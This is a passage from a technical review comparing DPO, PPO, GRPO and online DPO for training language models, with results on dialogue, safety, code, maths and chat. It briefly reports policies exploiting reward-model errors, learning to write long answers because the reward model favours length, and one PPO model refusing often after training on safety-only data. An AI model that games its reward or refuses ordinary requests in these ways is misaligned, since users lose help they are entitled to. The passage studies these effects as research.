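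The derivation of DPO implies that PPO solutions minimise the DPO loss. A policy's DPO loss is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so it cannot fall below the lowest loss a reward model can reach. If a reward model reaches this minimum, the implicit reward of the best policy for it equals the model's score up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels within each pair, so that policy has the lowest possible DPO loss. DPO is therefore still subject to reward-model errors, even though it does not use a separate reward model. If a reward model fits the data but overrates some bad answers, and PPO exploits the error, the resulting bad policy also minimises the DPO loss.

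To show that the reverse is false, the researchers used a single prompt with three possible answers and a dataset with one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

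$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right).$$

The DPO loss is zero whenever the policy gives the rejected answer probability $b = 0$ and the preferred answer any positive probability $a$. A policy can therefore put 0.9 on $y_3$, an answer that nobody has judged, and still have zero loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is finite, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

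The example depends on the reference model giving $y_3$ zero probability. Language models give every token some probability, and the derivation of DPO assumes this. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an ideal PPO run would also put 0.9 on $y_3$ if the reward model scored $y_3$ about 0.84 above $y_1$, and $y_2$ far below both. The dataset contains no comparison with $y_3$, so this reward model fits the data as well as one that gives $y_3$ a very low score. In general, if every reference probability is positive, any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward, so DPO and PPO have the same solutions.

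The DPO loss does not determine the probability of $y_3$, even with more realistic labels. If judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when $a = 4b$. The probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ could then be 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, or 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. But the reward-model loss does not determine the score of $y_3$ either.

The practical result depends on which of these solutions training finds. If the policy were a table with a separate score for each answer, DPO would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. Starting from 0.001, $y_3$ would become even less likely as $y_1$ became more likely, and DPO would end up close to the PPO solution. The bad outcome requires shared parameters, so that an update meant for $y_1$ and $y_2$ also makes $y_3$ more likely. Razin and colleagues observed this in a real model when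 training it to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

Xu and colleagues looked for the same effect in small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the answers it generates. If an unwanted answer becomes common, PPO will generate it and the penalty will reduce its reward. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.68 units of reward each time PPO generates an answer whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.9. DPO computes log-ratios only for stored answers, so it would not measure this change directly.

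The argument for PPO is therefore stronger as a claim about training than about exact solutions. Throughout training, PPO scores the current policy's outputs, but those scores are only as reliable as the reward model.

### Dialogue and safety

The main dialogue experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and HH-RLHF, the set of 170,000 Anthropic comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues had also used. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.532 to the SFT model, 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO.

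GPT-4 then compared answers to 100 prompts. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. PPO beat DPO 42 times and lost 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, which makes a real difference more likely. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28 in GPT-4's judgments and 38 to 33 in the human ones.

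The safety results are clearer. In the SafeRLHF dataset, people labelled each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues counted the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They scored the trained models with evaluation models released with the dataset. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's creators.

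| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| the same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| the same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

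Some versions of DPO produced a helpful model and others a safe one, but none produced a model that was both. The most helpful DPO model beat the standard PPO model on helpfulness, but nearly a fifth of its answers were unsafe. DPO also depended much more than PPO on the extra SFT stage, which raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. That stage reduces the mismatch DPO has to overcome by moving the starting model closer to the answers in the preference data.

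Poor data could still hurt PPO. When the researchers kept only pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04. The model often refused to answer, because the reward model had learned only about safety and a refusal is always safe.

### Programming

The programming experiments used verifiable rewards instead of a learned reward model. APPS is a collection of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. If all five failed, they took a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

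The second benchmark, CodeContests, has harder competition problems. A model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, tries them on public tests and submits ten to the hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For APPS, it covers the introductory problems, with five attempts at each.

| Method | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
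| Offline DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 36.4 | 44.4 | 22.4 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but it improved on SFT only in the two larger models. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems. On APPS's competition-level problems, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 3.9% to 9.1%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.7%. On CodeContests, PPO also beat AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter DeepMind system that scored 16.4%.

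Offline DPO's score of zero shows that standard DPO can fail badly on code, but not that every offline method must. The run had collapsed, and after one pass over the data the model was writing meaningless fragments of code. Its preference pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and two programs for the same problem can share much of their text. If the model represented them similarly, the run may have been an extreme case of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues later described. Adding an SFT term to the loss is one remedy, but Xu and colleagues did not report doing so.

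Iterative DPO ended up below SFT at all three sizes. This result is harder to dismiss because the labels came from tests and were nearly perfect. Iterative DPO may have done poorly partly because its chosen answers on the hardest problems came from the dataset rather than the model.

Another test on APPS varied the reference model. With a 13-billion-parameter SFT model as the reference, PPO solved 15.1% of all problems and DPO solved 12.8%. With the pretrained model as the reference, PPO solved 13.8% and DPO solved 0.24%. On this task, DPO depended on a good SFT stage far more than PPO did.

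### How much depended on tuning

PPO needed substantial tuning to achieve its results on code. Xu and colleagues started with a plain version that used batches of 64 answers, then made three changes. They first added advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then increased the batch size, to 512 by default, to make each update less noisy. Finally, they made the reference model a slow-moving average of the policy's recent parameters, so the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to the original SFT model.

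| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Plain PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's introductory APPS score by more than half. On that result alone, iterative DPO would have looked far better, at 34.2%. On dialogue, the same three changes made almost no difference, and even plain PPO scored well above DPO. Poor settings can therefore explain some of PPO's bad results elsewhere, but their effect depends on the task.

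The moving reference model also changes the comparison, because DPO and PPO share an objective only if they use the same fixed reference. It also lets the policy end up further from the SFT model. However, PPO's lead does not depend on the moving reference, since PPO had already reached 42.3% without it.

The researchers put less work into the DPO runs. They tried several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$, but they list a single learning rate. On code, they trained DPO for one epoch because performance was getting worse, whereas they trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. More tuning might have helped DPO, although changing $\beta$ made little difference to it in either domain. PPO was more sensitive to $\beta$ on dialogue, where raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, which was still above DPO's best score.

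### A comparison with identical preference data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of abilities. They trained the same open SFT model with each method on the same preference data. Averaged over several datasets, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Xu and colleagues also found PPO ahead on code and safety, but by far larger margins.

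In the same study's comparison of 14 preference datasets, better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, more than PPO gained over DPO in any area. Synthetic datasets with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty worked best. The accuracy of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers, which fits the later finding by Geng and colleagues that a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers.

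Larger and better-trained reward models raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but did little for other abilities. Adding unlabelled prompts for PPO helped when they matched the target, such as mathematics prompts for a mathematics test, but had little effect on overall performance. Ivison and colleagues therefore ranked data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking weakens the argument for PPO that only it can use a separate reward model and new prompts, since both contributed little outside mathematics. A developer with poor preference data would probably gain more from replacing the data than from switching to PPO.

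### Later comparisons from the same starting model

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use GRPO instead of PPO. The substitution seems reasonable where researchers have tested it. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains one model to reproduce the reasoning of several cooperating agents, compared PPO and GRPO using the same fixed reward model. Their scores differed by less than 0.7 points on every test, with PPO usually ahead.

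Three studies directly compare GRPO with offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checked answers and, in separate runs, on chat prompts scored by a reward model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K using a shared codebase. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, trained a language model to turn written business problems into mathematical models and code. A typical problem is deciding how much stock a warehouse should order each month when demand is uncertain.

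| Test | Model | Start | Offline DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 31.2 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| MATH, after training on GSM8K | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | – | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 27.3 | 53.2 | 75.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1, 8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 |
| Dynamic programming | Qwen 2.5, 7B, after SFT | 34.1 | 40.2 | 58.3 |

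Li's ranking of DPO and GRPO changed with model size, from a slight DPO lead in the smallest model to an 8.9-point GRPO lead in the next size up. GRPO's lead disappeared when Li tested the same models on the harder MATH problems, which suggests that GRPO training had mainly improved performance on the kind of problem used in training. Li had too few GPUs to run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether the gap keeps growing. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but Li notes that it used only one model scale.

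The choice of GRPO variant mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. Two other variants of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both below DPO. SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.4%, only 3.6 points below the best GRPO variant. Li used the same learning rate for DPO and GRPO, which simplifies the comparison but may favour one method.

On dynamic programming, GRPO led DPO by 18 points on the easy problems and by 19 on the hard ones. DPO solved 9 of the 42 hard problems, the same number as the SFT model, while GRPO solved 17. Zhou and colleagues built the DPO pairs by sampling the SFT model's attempts at the training problems and pairing correct attempts with incorrect ones, so problems the SFT model never solved produced no pairs. GRPO training kept generating new attempts as the policy improved. It also gave a small reward for code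 that ran but returned the wrong answer.

The study's formula for DPO leaves out the reference model, so the runs may not have used the standard loss. GRPO also took about eight times as long as DPO on the same hardware, and the researchers did not test DPO with that much computation. GRPO without SFT reached only 23.5%, well below SFT alone, so reinforcement learning was not a substitute for SFT here.

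More computation alone does not seem to explain GRPO's success. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates answers and trains the model on the good ones. On the same prompts, GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the main test, even when both methods generated the same number of answers. On 200 harder problems of a different kind, it led by 3.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison does not include DPO, which also learns from bad answers, but it shows that fine-tuning a model on its own good answers can work much less well than reinforcement learning.

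### Small gaps and reversals

Other comparisons found almost no difference. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of the UltraFeedback preference data. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, the three methods scored as follows.

| Model | Start | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
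|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 | 7.35 |

DPO, PPO and GRPO came within 0.25 points of one another in each family, but none of them changed a model's score by more than 0.15 points. The models had already been through instruction training, and the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. When training changes so little, similar final scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

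*StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a language model for statistics, also found small differences. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO beat the best of three GRPO settings by less than a point on two benchmarks and trailed it by 0.35 points on the third.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examines whether a model bases its answer on a supplied document even when the document contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Among nine ways of training the same starting model, DPO clearly produced the largest gains, and it came close to a perfect score on questions like those in its training pairs. The GRPO versions gained little on this measure, but one that rewarded correct answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, from 0.442 to 0.563. GRPO improved what its reward measured,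 and that reward did not specifically target conflicts between document and memory. Training on well-chosen pairs can work better than online training with a less relevant reward.

The comparison with the most closely matched training resources is in *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains a therapy chatbot with 4 billion parameters. DPO and GRPO started from the same model, used the same reward and received about the same number of judged conversations. The ranking varied between skills. DPO did best on pacing, while a method that only rewrites the chatbot's instructions did best on interpersonal effectiveness and setting homework.

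### Where the gap is large

The largest differences are in competitive programming, dynamic programming and open-ended chat. PPO led iterative DPO by 19 points on CodeContests, and GRPO led offline DPO by 18 points on dynamic programming. A program can check the answers in both tasks, and the starting model failed on most problems in each. But the gap can be small even when answers are checkable. It was 4.4 points on MATH500, and there was no gap on MATH in the smaller model.

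Chat is the surprising case, because the reward comes from a learned model that PPO or GRPO might exploit. GRPO still led by 22 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by almost 17 when Lanchantin and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead of an older version of GPT-4. The same reward model labelled the offline pairs and scored GRPO's answers, so better labels cannot explain the difference. Xu and colleagues had earlier found a much smaller advantage in dialogue.

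These results are strong evidence against relying on one round of offline DPO for difficult checkable tasks or for chat, at least when a developer can afford the alternative. They are weaker evidence for PPO's method of updating the policy, because online DPO did about as well as GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

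## The case for DPO on fresh samples and labels

Most objections to offline DPO concern its fixed dataset. A developer can address many of them by keeping the DPO loss and regenerating the responses and labels as the policy changes. Supporters argue that this provides most of the benefit of PPO or GRPO without a value function or a clipped ratio. It also works with slightly outdated samples, which makes generation easier to organise.

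### One round of online DPO

Online and iterative DPO follow the same steps and differ only in how often step 5 happens.

1. The generating copy of the policy writes $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch, usually at a temperature of about 1 so that the answers differ.
2. A judge scores the answers. The judge can be a person, a reward model, a prompted language model or a program that checks results.
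3. The training program takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the judge only passes or fails answers, the program picks one at random from each group and skips the prompt when all $K$ answers passed or all failed.
4. The policy and the reference model compute the log-probabilities of the two answers, and the program makes a DPO update. It treats the answers as fixed text, so no gradient passes through the sampling or the judging.
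5. After every $s$ updates, the program copies the trained weights into the generating copy. It may also copy them into the reference model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives nearly the same recipe with $s = 1$ and ranks it between DPO and PPO in complexity, because it needs a reward model but no value function.

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. DPO trains on only the first and last, whereas GRPO trains on all four. Sampling more answers per prompt (a larger $K$) widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but with diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two answers, 2.8 for eight and 3.3 for twelve.

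With a pass/fail judge, $K$ also determines how many prompts are usable. If each answer passes with probability $p$, a prompt yields a pair with probability $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$. For a hard problem with $p = 0.1$, this is 18% with two answers and 57% with eight.

Even with fresh data, DPO has a theoretical weakness. GRPO and PPO estimate how to increase the expected reward, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that lowering DPO's loss is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

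### Fixing or updating the reference model

The choice of reference model affects how far the policy can move. With a fixed reference and a fixed reward, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, however many rounds a developer runs. If each round instead reaches its optimum and that policy becomes the next reference, the result after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

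Updating the reference after each of $k$ rounds is the same as running one round with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4 after one round and by about 400 after three. The KL penalty therefore weakens over time, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

Replacing the reference with the current policy also restores the strength of the updates, because it sets every margin back to zero. In the DPO loss, a pair with a margin of 3 has about a tenth of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) likewise argue in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that a frozen reference makes gradients decay as the policy drifts.

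Updating the reference model and keeping it fixed have both worked in experiments. In the 2024 safety tests, Xu and colleagues made the latest DPO model the reference at every iteration. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after one iteration, 99.7% after two and 99.9% after three, while helpfulness barely changed. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed for chat and still got large gains, but in mathematics a fixed reference made online DPO more likely to collapse into very short answers. They also report that an earlier study, *BPO* (2024), found that semi-online DPO could beat fully online DPO when the reference was updated more often. *BPO* tested only tasks without verifiable answers.

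### A language model as the judge at every step

People cannot easily label answers while a model trains. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, observed that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples. They replaced the human judge with a prompted language model and were among the first to test DPO with such a judge labelling answers at every update.

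The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models in the experiments, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. At each step the policy generated two answers per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. The offline runs used existing human preferences. Human raters then compared the best online and offline models.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
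|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The offline model's win rate on summaries fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online model's kept rising. Two other losses for preference pairs, IPO and SLiC, gained as much from online training as DPO did. When raters chose among four summaries, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, and those of two reinforcement learning baselines 6% and 3%. The other 26% were ties. Online DPO wrote longer summaries, but raters also scored its summaries higher than those of the same length from the other methods.

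These results combine the effect of fresh answers with the effect of different labels. The problem is visible when Guo and colleagues repeat the summarisation experiment with smaller judges. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each alternative, with another model, Gemini Pro, judging the comparisons. RLHF used a reward model trained on human preferences, and RLAIF used one trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences.

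| Judge during training | vs SFT | vs offline DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

On this task, online DPO with a judge no larger than the policy improved on SFT but lost to offline DPO with human labels, so fresh answers did not make up for a weak judge. On helpful dialogue, however, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time, with PaLM 2-XS judging the answers of the larger PaLM 2-S.

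Another test gave online DPO the same reward model as RLAIF, to separate the effect of the judge from that of the training method. Online DPO still beat RLAIF, which suggests that the DPO loss works better than that reinforcement learning setup. But this version of online DPO won less than 30% of comparisons against the version with PaLM 2-L judging directly. The reward model was trained on answers collected before the policy's training began, so it may have become less accurate as the policy changed.

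A prompted judge is also easy to redirect. Asking it to prefer "helpful and very short" answers cut the average answer from about 120 tokens to 40 without any new labels. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

Online DPO is not necessarily the most efficient way to use fresh judgements. Reducing a judgement to a preference pair discards information about how much better one answer is. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, asked the judge for scores instead and used them to weight a form of SFT on fresh answers. The scores agreed with people more often than the judge's pairwise choices did, and the method outperformed online DPO. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that online DPO, IPO and SLiC needed much longer training than its own regression method.

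### Six rounds of human labels in Llama 3

Meta used a slower version of the same idea for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons and no online reinforcement learning.

In each round, annotators compared two answers to a prompt, each from a different recent model. They recorded how strong their preference was and sometimes edited the better answer to improve it. The developers trained a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. They then sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from the latest chat model and used the reward model to select the best for SFT. Next they ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, so that the pairs resembled what the current model would write. As the models improved, the developers also asked for harder prompts.

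They changed the DPO loss in two ways. First, they excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss pushes their likelihood up and down at once. Including them sometimes led to repetitive endings or abrupt stops. Second, they added an SFT term on the chosen answer with a weight of 0.2, a remedy that Razin and colleagues later tested against likelihood displacement.

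Meta also tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, particularly at following precise instructions. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and does not compare six rounds with a single round on the same amount of data. Llama 3 shows that iterative DPO works at very large scale, but not how much the repeated collection contributed.

Fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on its own freshly generated code did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs, asked the model to fix the failures and kept only the dialogues that passed every check.

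### How often the answers need refreshing

Guo and colleagues refreshed the answers at every update, and Meta refreshed them six times. Lanchantin and colleagues compared several refresh intervals in one setup. For the mathematics experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from the NuminaMath collection and tested the models on Math500, 1,980 held-out NuminaMath problems and AMC23, a set of competition problems.

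| Training | Interval $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough to get the full benefit. The three refreshed DPO runs and GRPO are within 1.7 points of one another on Math500, where each score has a standard error of just over 1 point. The differences on AMC23 are larger, but so are the standard errors, at 4 to 5 points. Offline DPO scores below all four runs on every test.

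With batches of 64 problems, an interval of 100 steps lets the system generate answers to 6,400 problems in parallel before it needs new weights. This matters most for large models and for agents, whose attempts can take a long time. Online DPO updates on only two answers per prompt, so a training step needs less memory than one with GRPO.

For chat, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, as the judge. They tested the results on two chat benchmarks, each with two GPT-4 models as judges. The column headings in their main chat table appear to be partly swapped. The headings label 32.0 for the starting model and 62.8 for online DPO as Arena-Hard scores from the older judge, but a later table lists both as AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o, and the format of the error margins supports the later table. The following table uses the corrected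 order.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, older GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, older GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

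Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and judge. It also beat GRPO in three of the four columns. Semi-online DPO usually came close to fully online training, although the run with $s = 10$ scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

The chat experiment may exaggerate the weakness of offline training. Each run lasted 1,500 updates on batches of 32, so it went through the same 1,000 prompts about 48 times. Online training produced new kinds of answers to those prompts as the policy changed, while offline training could only use answers from the starting model. A developer who trains offline would normally use many more prompts. The mathematics experiment had over 250,000 problems available, and offline DPO came much closer to online training there.

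In the mathematics comparison, the refreshed DPO runs updated the reference model and the offline run did not, so those updates may explain part of the gap. They cannot explain the chat results, because every chat run kept the reference fixed.

### Collapse, length and instability

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. Their most useful fix was to increase $\epsilon$, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus $\epsilon$. If the typical size is $10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, even a gradient that is mostly noise produces a nearly full-sized step. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, the value they used for mathematics, shrinks that step to about 1% of its former size. Training then converges more slowly, which a higher learning rate can offset.

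The acceptable interval also depended on the task. An interval of 100 worked in mathematics but made training too unstable with the chat settings. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that GRPO's stability limit depends approximately on the product of the interval and the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would allow about twice the interval. That rule cannot explain the difference here, since both tasks used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The chat runs had a $\beta$ ten times smaller and the lower value of $\epsilon$, and either could have made old samples more harmful.

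In chat, the reward model gave long answers higher scores and the policy learned to write them, so the researchers selected checkpoints by a reward adjusted for length. In mathematics, the starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so in unstable runs the policy kept shortening its answers until accuracy fell. In stable runs, length gradually increased.

Refreshed training in mathematics, with either DPO or GRPO, also substantially reduced entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, which leaves fewer useful pairs. Entropy did not fall with offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on the training answers, which in that run came from the starting model. They tried adding a reward for higher entropy but could not keep it stable. Chat training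 reduced entropy less.

Changing the loss made little difference in these experiments, and mattered far less than how recent the answers were. Adding an SFT term like Meta's did not help, probably because the chosen answers were not becoming much less likely without it. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gave about the same result as using one random pair, and so did combining the DPO and GRPO losses.

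### Why iterative DPO failed on code in 2024

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 programming experiments, where iterative DPO ended up worse than SFT. The two studies use the same loss but differ in at least four ways.

The most important difference is probably the source of the chosen answers. Xu and colleagues used dataset solutions whenever all five sampled programs failed. If the training problems were about as hard for their 34-billion-parameter SFT model as the test problems, between 61% and 96% of the pairs at each level matched a dataset solution with the model's own program. The two programs in such a pair differ in correctness, but also in layout, variable names and other features of style, and DPO amplifies all of these differences. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped problems for which the model hadn't produced both a correct and an incorrect answer.

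A smaller code study fits this explanation. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used tests to label about 3,000 pairs of programs. Both models tested did better when trained on pairs they had written themselves than on pairs written by another model, by between 0.5 and 3.7 points on all four measures. Each model's own programs formed a single dataset that was never refreshed, so the gain came from which model wrote the programs.

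The refresh interval also differed. The 2024 paper describes sampling programs from the base model but does not state how often they were resampled for the code tasks. That suggests an interval much longer than the 100 updates that worked in mathematics.

The tasks and starting models differed too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's repeated SFT and DPO, and it solved nearly half of the Math500 problems before the experiment. Xu and colleagues started from Code Llama models that had been through only SFT and rarely solved the problems they were given. These models therefore had few correct answers of their own to learn from, and a shorter interval would not have helped much until they found more.

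Lanchantin and colleagues did not test code, so they have not shown that frequent refreshing would close the gap with PPO on competitive programming. But their results show that the 2024 failure is not a general property of DPO with verifiable rewards.

### Offline and online sweeps for Apertus 1.5

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Apertus 1.5, a family of open models developed by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports dozens of DPO runs for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Unlike Lanchantin and colleagues, they trained offline DPO on answers from much stronger models. For each of about 246,000 prompts, 24 models with up to 675 billion parameters wrote answers. A language model scored them, and the best and worst became the preference pair. Online DPO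 used the same prompts but sampled 12 answers per prompt from the 8B policy or eight from the 70B policy.

Tuning the offline loss produced substantial gains. In a grid of 60 runs from the earlier Apertus 1.0 8B, standard DPO raised the average benchmark score from 47.8 to at most 51.9, while length-normalised DPO reached 53.4. A comparison that used only the standard loss would have understated the gains possible with the fixed dataset.

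The team tried online DPO at three learning rates, starting from an intermediate Apertus 1.5 8B model. The best run gained 4.4 points over SFT, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO. However, because of a software fault, the answers in these runs came from the initial policy instead of the current one. The runs were effectively offline DPO on the model's own answers, so they cannot show how much sampling from the current policy adds.

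The next comparison, apparently made after the fix, started from another intermediate 8B model. The held-out column averages six benchmarks that the team did not use to guide development.

| Training | Development average | Held-out average | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.4 | 49.3 | 20.4 | 78.2 |
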